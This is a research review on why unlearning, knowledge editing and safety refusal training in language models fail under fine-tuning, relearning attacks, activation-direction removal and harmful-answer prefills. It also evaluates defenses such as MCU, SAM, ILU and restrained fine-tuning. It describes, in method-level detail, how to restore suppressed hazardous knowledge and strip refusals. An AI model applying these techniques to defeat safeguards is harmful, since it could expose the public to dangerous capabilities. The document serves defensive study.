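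Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that sets 4.5 to 15.3 percent of an edited layer's weights to zero. On edits it had not been trained on, the mask made the old answer more probable than the new one in 68 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and editing method (ROME or MEMIT). With the mask, the model's top answer matched the original model's in 60 to 78 percent of cases. They attribute the suppression of the old fact to an unusually strong signal from the edited layer, which draws later layers' attention away from that fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that edited models revert to their original answers in certain contexts, so a prompt can sometimes counteract the suppression.

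Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a new answer without bringing back an old one that the model still stores. However, both recovery methods were tested on freshly edited models, before any fine-tuning. Applying them after fine-tuning would show whether "Microsoft" could still be recovered from the model that had started to answer "Intel".

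## Relearning after unlearning

Unlike a knowledge edit, unlearning doesn't aim at a particular new answer, so the model's response to questions about the unlearned material depends on the training objective. Most experiments on relearning use one of three objectives, which Xiao and colleagues write in a common notation.

### Three training objectives

Gradient ascent minimizes the average log-probability of the texts to be forgotten:

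*L_GA = E[log π(x)]*

Here *π(x)* is the probability the model gives to a text *x*, and *E* is the average over the forget set. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling, and the model's other abilities can keep getting worse, long after the model has stopped producing the text.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, whose probabilities are *π_ref*:

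*L_NPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(π(x) / π_ref(x)))]*

The function *σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a small positive setting. Differentiating the loss shows that each text pushes on the weights as it would under gradient ascent, multiplied by

*w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = π(x) / π_ref(x)*

Before unlearning, *r* and *w* are both 1. If *β* is 0.1 and a text has become ten billion times less probable, then *r^β* is 0.1 and *w* is 0.18, so the text's push is less than a fifth of what it was.

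Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead of the output probabilities. The developer picks a layer, draws one random vector *u*, and trains the model to produce activations close to it on every token *t* of the forget set:

*L_RMU = E[Σ ‖h(t) − cu‖²]*

The setting *c* fixes the length of the target. A second term keeps the activations on ordinary text near their original values. The later layers therefore receive much the same meaningless vector for any dangerous question, and the model writes gibberish.

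### The first signs of trouble

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ten unrelated examples restored most of what it had unlearned (described in Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*). Hu and colleagues used the term "benign relearning" for cases where fine-tuning on harmless data restores unlearned content. In one of their experiments, they made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on machine-written character descriptions that gave general facts, such as Harry's date of birth (described in Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning*). The model then reproduced the passage, which it could not have learned from the descriptions.

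Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, recovered knowledge without any training. They used a version of Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking through RMU. On dangerous prompts, its activation vectors suddenly became much longer at the eighth layer, where RMU had acted. For each subject, they averaged the difference between the unlearned and original models' activations on such prompts to get a "junk" direction. They then projected both directions out of the unlearned model's activations.

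The model became coherent again. It regained about 71 percent of the points it had lost on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and 45 percent on the hacking questions. But some of its fluent answers were wrong. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug, the original model named one, the RMU model produced mostly blank lines, and the repaired model answered that no such mutation was known. So RMU seems to have masked much of the knowledge with noise and made some of it harder to retrieve. The repair requires the original model, which someone who downloads only the unlearned one may not have.

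Unlearning additional material can also partly undo earlier unlearning. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 forget school biology, then chemistry, then physics. Its accuracy in biology fell from 64 to 36 percent after the first step, but rose to 41 percent after the second and 45 percent after the third. In most layers, the weight changes that suppressed chemistry pointed partly in the opposite direction from those that suppressed biology.

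### Which harmless data bring knowledge back

Hu and colleagues later built BLUR, a benchmark that sorts the fine-tuning data by topic, and concluded that data closer to the forgotten topic restore more of it. Yoon and colleagues found two flaws in this comparison. The datasets differed in size, and BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each, so the larger ones produced more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded peak recovery, most of the advantage of related data disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much performance on Harry Potter trivia as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

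Researchers suspected that the form of the fine-tuning sentences mattered more than their topic. To test this, they took a Llama 2 model that had learned about the 200 invented authors in TOFU and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about authors the model had not been told to forget, but these asked for full names in the same wording as the test.

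With all three unlearning methods, training on name questions about other people restored more forgotten names than training on questions about the forgotten authors, even though only the latter contained those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, while the name questions about other people restored forgotten names after a few updates. An answer counted only if it included the exact full name, so a model that had lost the names could hardly have guessed them. The training evidently restored a kind of answer that unlearning had suppressed.

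Whether "syntax" is the right word for this is less clear. Yoon and colleagues measure similarity by counting the single-character changes that turn one string into another and dividing by the length of the longer string:

*similarity = 1 − changes / length*

The name questions scored 0.45 for similarity to the test questions, and the other questions scored 0.23. But by the same measure, "Lorem ipsum" is about as close to the Harry Potter trivia as English prose on the subject is, so low scores are weak evidence about grammar. The two TOFU sets also differ in both what they ask for and how they word it. Questions that asked for full names in varied wording would separate the effects of content and wording. The researchers' remedy, paraphrasing the forget set in many forms before unlearning, did reduce relearning, which supports their account.

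The effect of unrelated data also varies between studies. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples from the forget set or on related subjects fully restored the knowledge, while irrelevant samples restored none. The related subjects could be far apart, since attacks with biology data also restored knowledge of hacking.

### Twelve methods under attack

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study that they first released in 2025, compared twelve methods on the biology part of WMDP. Some, including NPO, push the output probabilities away from the original model's. Others, including RMU, disrupt the activations, and a few train the model to decline. The researchers unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method and attacked the results in three ways:

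- **In-domain relearning:** 100 steps of training on the forget set, with four texts per step.
- **Unrelated fine-tuning:** 250 steps, with 32 examples per step, on school mathematics (GSM8K), the sentiment of film reviews, or whether one sentence follows from another.
- **Adversarial prompts:** an improved version of the automated GCG search.

Training on the forget set generally restored the most of what had been unlearned. NPO and related methods resisted this better than RMU, but RMU was more resistant to unrelated fine-tuning. Resistance to adversarial prompts correlated more strongly with resistance to in-domain relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. A developer who tests an unlearned model only by fine-tuning it on ordinary customer data therefore learns little about how well it would resist an attacker.

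The researchers repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of biology questions that each model answered correctly.

| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36 | 32 |
| Then trained on the forget set | 69 | 79 |
| Then trained on school mathematics | 60 | 32 |
| Then trained on sentence pairs | 70 | 35 |
| Then trained on film reviews | 53 | 36 |

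For NPO, sentence pairs with no connection to biology restored as much as the forget set itself.

NPO's better resistance to direct attack is partly a sign of damage. After unlearning, the NPO version of Qwen solved none of the problems in a mathematics test, while the RMU version solved 90 percent. The NPO version of Llama answered an open question about viruses by repeating a meaningless string. Fan, Wang and colleagues suggest that such a model is harder to attack with prompts because it can't express what an attacker wants. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same problem among eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points after relearning, while the versions whose general behavior had changed most regained little because they had collapsed.

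### Six models and some school mathematics

In a small forum project from August 2026, the author fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, an unrelated dataset, and measured biology knowledge (WMDP) and general knowledge (MMLU) before and after. The original model answered 73.2 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The table leaves out two versions that used ILU, a modification explained below.

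| Method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics removed nearly all of RMU's effect. The mathematics can't have taught the model virology, and the model's general knowledge fell slightly, so overall improvement doesn't explain the rise in its biology score. The gradient-ascent result is harder to interpret because that model was guessing on MMLU before the fine-tuning, which evidently improved its general ability.

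The RMU figure conflicts with the benchmark study, where the RMU model's score barely changed after the same kind of training. The benchmark study used a different RMU model and stopped training after 250 steps, and either difference could have affected the result. Wang and colleagues trained until accuracy on the new task leveled off. Their RMU version of Zephyr answered 32 percent of the biology questions correctly after unlearning. It averaged 58 percent during fine-tuning on six unrelated tasks, close to the original model's 64 percent. These results support the forum project's main finding, and the benchmark's favorable result for RMU may hold only for short training runs.

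Choosing the correct answer from four options doesn't prove that a model can use the knowledge. In a separate test, the forum project's author restored scores by removing a direction from the activations, as Arditi and Chughtai had done, instead of training the models. This raised RMU's biology score to 53.9 percent. The author then had the models explain a sample of the answers that had changed. Only 40 percent of the explanations from the RMU model, and 47 percent from an ILU version of it, supported the correct answer. The rest contradicted it, made no sense or had nothing to do with it.

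Some of the unsound explanations resulted from damage done by unlearning rather than from incomplete recovery. Even when the models answered a question correctly both before and after the direction was removed, only 60 to 63 percent of their explanations were sound. For recovered answers, the share was 13 to 23 percentage points lower. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern, but the author knew which answers came from which condition.

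The project also tested whether unlearned models retain the targeted knowledge but refuse to output it. It found a usable refusal direction in only one model, the ILU version of RMU. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to zero but did not change the biology score, so unlearning and refusal worked separately in that model.

One person ran this project, using one base model, one fine-tuning dataset and small samples of text. The 41-point jump is too large to put down to chance and agrees with the results on Zephyr. The percentages of sound explanations are much less certain, but they give a reason to treat "70 percent, against 73 originally" as an upper estimate of the usable knowledge that returned.

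### Why recovery is fast

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on which activations unlearning changes. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set and found the directions along which its activations varied most from token to token. A few directions accounted for most of the variance, and these tend to carry what many texts have in common. For each direction *v*, they then measured how much of the change from unlearning a relearning attack had reversed:

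*recovery = vᵀ(h_u − h_r) / vᵀ(h_u − h_o)*

The three activations are the original one (*h_o*), the one after unlearning (*h_u*) and the one after relearning (*h_r*). A value of 1 means the activation has returned to its original value along that direction, and 0 means it hasn't moved back at all.

Gradient ascent mostly changed the model along high-variance directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along low-variance directions. NPO and RMU showed the same pattern, as did models unlearned and retrained with LoRA.

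In their theory, each training step removes a fixed share of the remaining change along a direction, and this share is proportional to the variance *σ²* of the activations along it. After *T* steps,

*recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)*

where *c* is a constant that depends on the training. Suppose that one direction is 95 percent recovered. Then exp(−*cσ²T*) = 0.05, and *cσ²T* is about 3. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03, so recovery is 1 − exp(−0.03), or about 3 percent. That direction needs a hundred times as many steps to reach 95 percent. An unlearning method that mostly changes the high-variance directions has therefore put its work where an attacker can undo it soonest. This would also explain why loosely related data can be enough, since many kinds of text use the same few directions.

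The theory makes the strong assumptions that the network is linear around its starting weights and that a training step on one text shifts the activations of every other text in the same way and by the same amount. Xiao and colleagues consider this reasonable for short training runs, but their relearning attacks make up to 100 passes through the data. The measurements are also less reliable for low-variance directions, because recovery is calculated by dividing by the change that unlearning made, which was close to zero along those directions.

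The formula predicts that recovery is slow, but that every direction returns after enough training steps. The researchers argue, however, that low-variance directions never return, because they hold details peculiar to each text and the training signals from different texts cancel out. This may protect facts the attacker doesn't have, but it doesn't protect against someone who trains on the forgotten facts themselves, because that training data contains the missing details.

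### Moving the change to other directions

If the account is right, unlearning should last longer when it acts on low-variance directions. As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose minor component unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the average direction and the highest-variance directions from each activation before computing the unlearning loss. Minimizing this loss then does not require changing the model along those directions.

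They tested it with Deeb and Roger's method of retraining a model on some facts and questioning it about others. Besides RMU, they used an objective called MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the MLP layers to be perpendicular to their original values. They also tried gradient filtering, an earlier technique that removes the most common directions from each weight update. The table shows accuracy after relearning, in percent.

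| Method | Hacking | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + filtering | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + filtering + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

MCU barely helped on hacking and biology when added to RMU alone. This counts against variance as the whole explanation, because the loss was no longer pushing along the directions that supposedly made RMU fragile. The researchers note that the weight updates could still have moved those directions indirectly. In the successful combination, filtering lowered the hacking score by 18.6 points and MCU lowered it by another 5.6. General knowledge stayed within a point of the original model's, so the low scores don't come from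 general damage to the model.

The best support for the variance account comes from a control experiment in which the researchers subtracted the same number of random directions instead of the highest-variance ones. The hacking score after relearning was 37.6 percent, no better than with filtering alone, so the benefit came from subtracting the high-variance directions. The advantage also held among models that had forgotten equally well before the attack (32.6 percent with MCU and 38.9 percent without).

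The training budget is a bigger problem. The attacks made 100 passes through the data for hacking and biology and 30 for the dates. Xiao and colleagues report the best score during training, because some attacks peaked early and then got worse. But by their formula, a direction that looks untouched after 100 passes could return after 10,000, and a more suitable learning rate might bring it back sooner. Running the same attack with several budgets and learning rates would show whether the score levels off near 31.6 percent or keeps rising.

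They also tried an attack designed against their method, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. It brought the hacking score to only 28.7 percent, less than ordinary retraining did, so it was not the harder test they intended. The attack also requires the original model, and an attacker who had that would not need to retrain the unlearned one.

### Flat regions and invariance

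Other researchers locate the weakness in the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, began with an NPO model that lost its unlearning after a single pass through 20 to 60 samples from the forget set. In their view, unlearning had found a spot where the model forgets but from which a small step brings the knowledge back. They therefore train against the worst small step *δ* that an attacker could take:

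*minimize over θ: max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ*

Here *θ* stands for the weights and *ρ* for the length of the largest step considered. For a small *ρ*, the worst step points straight up the slope of the forget loss, and the first term becomes approximately

*L_forget(θ) + ρ ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖*

The extra term is the steepness of the loss, so training moves the model toward a flat region where small weight changes in any direction don't undo the forgetting. This applies sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which others had developed to help models generalize.

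Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), from Wang and colleagues, prepares the model for unrelated fine-tuning. It adds a penalty that uses an ordinary task, usually GSM8K:

*L = L_unlearn + λ (dℓ/dm)², evaluated at m = 1*

Here *ℓ* is the loss on the ordinary task when every output of the model is multiplied by *m*. The penalty is zero if rescaling the model's outputs slightly would not improve its performance on the task. The idea is that a model that already meets this condition on such tasks will not change much when someone fine-tunes it on one.

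Wang and colleagues compared both methods on Zephyr, which originally answered 64 percent of the biology questions. The relearning attack made one pass over 60 samples from the forget set.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning attack | Average during unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32 | 64 | 58 |
| RMU + SAM | 34 | 40 | – |
| RMU + ILU | 32 | 46 | 35 |
| NPO | 48 | 63 | 53 |
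| NPO + SAM | 44 | 46 | – |
| NPO + ILU | 44 | 50 | 44 |

SAM did better against the attack it was designed for, and ILU remained robust on tasks that were not used in its training. Adding more tasks to the ILU penalty did not improve robustness further.

SAM loses most of its advantage under a heavier attack. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues with up to 100 passes, RMU ended at 53.5 percent on hacking with SAM and 54.6 percent without it. SAM made no difference for NPO. It helped when combined with MLP Breaking and filtering, which held the hacking score to 28.5 percent, better than MCU's 31.6. The same combination did worse than MCU by 5 points on biology and 6 points on dates.

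A flat region of limited size would explain why SAM works against short attacks and not long ones. The formula covers only a very small region. The largest *ρ* tested in the benchmark study was 0.1. If one training step changed each of eight billion weights by 0.00002, the step's length would be 0.00002 × √8,000,000,000, or about 1.8, which is 18 times that *ρ*. Any protection that lasts for a whole pass must therefore come from the loss being smoother well outside that region. The formula doesn't guarantee this, though experiments can show it.

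The reasoning behind ILU is also incomplete. Multiplying all outputs by one number is only one of billions of changes that fine-tuning can make. The ILU models learned the new tasks about as well as the other models did, so fine-tuning on those tasks could still change them in other ways.

Wang and colleagues look for an explanation in the direction of the weight changes. Fine-tuning the NPO model partly reversed the weight changes from unlearning, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two sets of changes. With ILU, the cosine was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the unlearning changes. In the steered models of Glass and colleagues, unlike in the NPO model, fine-tuning reversed less than one percent of the edit, even when refusal returned. Wang and colleagues also report a puzzling cosine of −0.92 between NPO's changes and those of ordinary fine-tuning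 on the original model, although they chose GSM8K because its weight changes are nearly perpendicular to those from training on WMDP.

In the forum project, ILU gave weaker protection than in the original tests. After training on GSM8K, the biology score of the ILU version of RMU rose from 34.0 to 57.8 percent. The rise was smaller than without ILU, but it still undid more than half of the unlearning, even though GSM8K is the dataset that ILU normally uses to prepare the model. The score of the ILU version of NPO rose from 27.2 to 44.3 percent, but that model produced incoherent text, so its score is a poor measure of its knowledge.

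How far unlearning moves a model may affect relearning, as well as the direction it moves. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares ordinary training, which adjusts each entry of a weight matrix separately, with updates that take the structure of the whole matrix into account. After relearning on a tenth of the forget set, models unlearned with matrix-wide updates recovered less of the forgotten text, whichever unlearning objective was used. With NPO, the result stayed close to that of a model trained only on the retained data. With RMU, the matrix-wide updates had moved activations farther from their original values, and the researchers suggest that reversing a larger change takes more training.

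This is compatible with the variance formula, which gives the share of the change that an attack reverses. If the attack reverses half of the change in either case, a model that moved twice as far still ends up twice as far from where it began. But matrix-wide updates could also have shifted the change into low-variance directions. Measuring recovery along each direction under both kinds of update would show whether the size of the change or its direction slowed the relearning.

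## Shallow safety alignment and its loss under ordinary fine-tuning

Unlike unlearning, safety training usually leaves a model's knowledge in place and teaches the model to refuse requests for it. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can undo this refusal training. Researchers often explain this by calling safety training "shallow", but they use the word in three ways.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

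"Shallow" can mean that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, that refusal depends on the last few layers of the network, or that refusal depends on only a few directions among the billions of weights.

A change can be confined to the first token, to one layer, or to a low rank without being confined in the other two ways. A model uses all its layers to compute every token, so a change that appears only in the first token can come from any layer, and a change to the last layer can affect every token. Deleting the refusal direction, as Glass and colleagues did, makes a rank-one change to each of many matrices throughout the network. Retraining only the last layer could change it along thousands of directions.

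Refusal seems to depend on earlier layers of the network as well as the last ones. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the resulting models on sets of 30 harmful requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. In a Llama pair, copying the last five layers produced no refusals. Copying the first half of the network produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals on three sets, while copying the second half produced 0, 2 and 0. In a Qwen-based pair, the two halves contributed about equally on two sets, and the second half contributed more on the third.

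In both pairs, the MLP weights accounted for far more of the refusal behavior than the attention weights did. When the researchers copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful block in all six searches. This fits an observation in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) that activations for harmful and ordinary prompts start to separate in the middle layers.

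The claim about weight directions is also disputed. Wei and colleagues found that the regions critical to safety make up about 3 percent of the weights, or 2.5 percent of the ranks (as described by Zong and colleagues). But *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that the directions that strongly affect harmfulness also strongly affect usefulness. Refusal could therefore depend on a few directions that all affect usefulness too. If so, a developer who protected those directions would also limit what a customer's fine-tuning can teach the model.

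### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base versions, which had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. Then they gave each chat model and its base version the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer, and measured how much their predictions for token *k* differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, which means that once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

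A shallowly aligned model can still pass a safety test. Suppose, as an extreme case, that training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model seems safe, but anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest. Llama 2 chat was less extreme. It gave harmful content in 42 percent of cases when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57 percent when they supplied 40.

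Starting a reply with a refusal makes a harmful answer much less likely, even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests, but to only 2 percent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that begins this way rarely goes on to help, and the model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers just by making such openings likely. Llama 2 chat, the safety-trained version, began 96 percent of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

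Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example refusals don't start them with part of a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can't penalize how it continues one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training signal weakens at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result for supervised training and DPO, where the base model's tendency to continue a text as it began keeps the gradients at late positions small. Each update therefore leaves the model's predictions at those positions close to the base model's.

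Safety training is also quick to undo because its effect is concentrated in the first tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The first tokens of those answers had the lowest probabilities under the original model, so they produced the largest gradients and their probabilities changed the most. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5 percent to 22 percent after two training steps, 76 percent after four and 88 percent after six.

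### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues' first remedy trains the model to recover from a bad start. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, and minimized

*L = α E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) E[−log π(y′ | x′)]*

Here *x* is a harmful request, *h_≤k* the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, and *r* a refusal. Half the time *k* was 0, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term, which had most of the weight (*α* was 0.2), trained the model to repeat its own earlier answers *y′* to ordinary requests *x′*. After this training, supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer led the model to respond harmfully in 4.5 percent of cases, down from 57 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced the model's safety less than before, but fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe.

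Their other remedy changes the later fine-tuning instead. It multiplies each token's gradient by a weight that shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the safety-trained model:

*w = 2 / (1 + r^β), where r = π(token) / π_aligned(token)*

A larger *β* limits the change in a token's probability more strongly. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has tripled a token's probability, its weight is 0.73 if it is the first token, 0.20 if it is one of the next four, and 0.95 if it comes later. The table shows the harmful compliance rate for Llama 2 chat, which was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

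| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Restrained training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The restrained models learned the harmless tasks nearly as well, with the largest loss in mathematics (37 percent correct instead of 42). A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this method on its customers, but someone who downloads the weights can ignore it.

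Kazdan and colleagues have since developed NOICE, an attack that gets around defenses that protect only the opening tokens. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it trains the model on harmless requests with answers that first refuse and then comply. Because the answers still open with a refusal, restraining the opening tokens doesn't stop the attack.

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the opening of a reply decides the rest, so they have the model start each reply by assessing the user's intent and writing down a decision to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision. In attacks spread over several messages, the method raised the share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B from 60 to 90 percent. It also raised wrongful refusals on one test of harmless requests from 10 to 20 percent. The tests did not cover fine-tuning.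 Fine-tuning on customer data without written decisions could teach the model to skip that step, so this defense may be no more durable than an ordinary refusal.

### Collapse after a hundred harmless examples

Qi and colleagues found moderate safety losses after fine-tuning on harmless data, while *When Safety Routing Breaks*, from September 2026, reports much larger losses. The researchers used three versions of both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the released model and two with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They fine-tuned each version on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with machine-written answers. Full-parameter training on 100 examples took only 25 steps. The table shows harmful compliance on HEx-PHI, in percent.

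| Model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama + 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama + 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen + 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen + 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

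Fine-tuning on a hundred examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset, did similar damage. Alpaca also did similar damage when the researchers had used DPO for the safety training, raising compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 67 percent.

The 256 extra examples gave no protection against full-parameter training. The researchers call them "safety augmentation samples" and don't describe them further. The name and the matching number suggest they may be recovery examples like those Qi and colleagues proposed. If they are, this result counts against the earlier finding that such examples make safety last longer under harmless fine-tuning.

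The training also lowered the released Llama's MMLU score, from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, which is close to chance. The researchers emphasize that safety fell much further than knowledge. However, the two declines are hard to compare, because a small change in the model's scores for two opening tokens can turn a refusal into compliance.

### What changed inside the model

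The researchers attribute the collapse to a change in "Fisher sharpness", which measures how sensitive a behavior is to small changes in the weights. For each harmful request, they computed the gradient *g* of a refusal's log-probability with respect to the weights in one matrix. Sharpness is the largest average squared response to a step of length one in any direction *v*:

*λ = max E[(g·v)²]*

In their theory, moving the weights a short distance *a* in the most sensitive direction changes the model's output by about *½λa²*. If *λ* grows 11-fold, a step less than a third as long has the same effect.

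Extra safety training reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised sharpness for the correct answers only 1.2-fold in that matrix.

Sensitivity was also more concentrated for refusal than for science questions. In the model without extra training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49 percent of the total sensitivity of the top 64 directions for refusal, compared with 27 percent for science questions. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on a narrow route from recognizing harm to the output, and that fine-tuning disrupts the last part of that route.

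The rise in sharpness may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the refusal token a probability *p*. The derivative of log *p* with respect to the difference in the tokens' scores is 1 − *p*. This is 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and 0.9 when *p* is 0.1, so its square is 8,100 times larger when refusal is unlikely. Sharpness measured by this square therefore tends to fall when training makes refusals probable and rise when they become improbable, whatever the reason.

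The timing is also a problem, because the safety-trained models were unusually flat before fine-tuning, which should have protected them according to the theory. Measuring sharpness after each of the 25 steps would show whether it rises before the refusals disappear. The simpler explanation doesn't account for why the rise in sharpness was limited to the last layers, so where it rose may still be informative.

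The researchers then examined how the model's preference between refusing and complying develops from layer to layer. At the position of the first reply token, they took the residual stream after each layer and applied the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores. They subtracted the highest score of any compliance token from the highest score of any refusal token. In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, some of the refusal signal survived and the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

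To test for causes, they ran both models on the same prompt and copied the activation after one layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. The measure is the share of the difference in preference that the swap restores:

*effect = (m_swapped − m_fine-tuned) / (m_aligned − m_fine-tuned)*

Here *m* is the refusal score minus the compliance score at the output. Swapping the activation after the last layer restored 96.9 percent of the difference in *m* between the two models, and the researchers identify that layer as the main cause. But the model does almost nothing after the last layer except convert the activation to token scores, so the swap would nearly reproduce the other model's output even if all the damage had occurred in layer 10. Copying the last layer's weights, as Zong and colleagues did with theirs, would be a better test.

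### How easily refusal comes back

Training on 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0 percent in models that had been fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 safety examples did the same for models fine-tuned on 5,000. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered harmful compliance without further training, from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the Llama model trained on 256 extra examples and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the one trained on 10,000. The researchers conclude that the model's internal representations of harm were intact.

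Something from safety training may survive fine-tuning, but the opening phrase is poor evidence of this, because Qi and colleagues found that a similar phrase makes even a base model with no safety training safe. The 10-example result also lacks a comparison, because nobody checked how many examples a model without earlier safety training would need.

A safety evaluation also needs to include harmless requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 copies of one refusal, and it complied with no harmful requests but refused every ordinary instruction. When trained on 154 different refusals, it still refused two-thirds of ordinary instructions. The recovery runs in *When Safety Routing Breaks* left scores on most knowledge tests about the same, but these tests don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary requests.

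*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss on harmful content keeps its geometric structure through fine-tuning. The paper takes this as evidence that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviors to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing them.

### Do only some harmless examples do damage?

An older explanation, gradient conflict, is that fine-tuning damages safety when particular harmless examples happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful training would. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) and *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) give methods for finding such examples, and fine-tuning on the selected examples damages safety.

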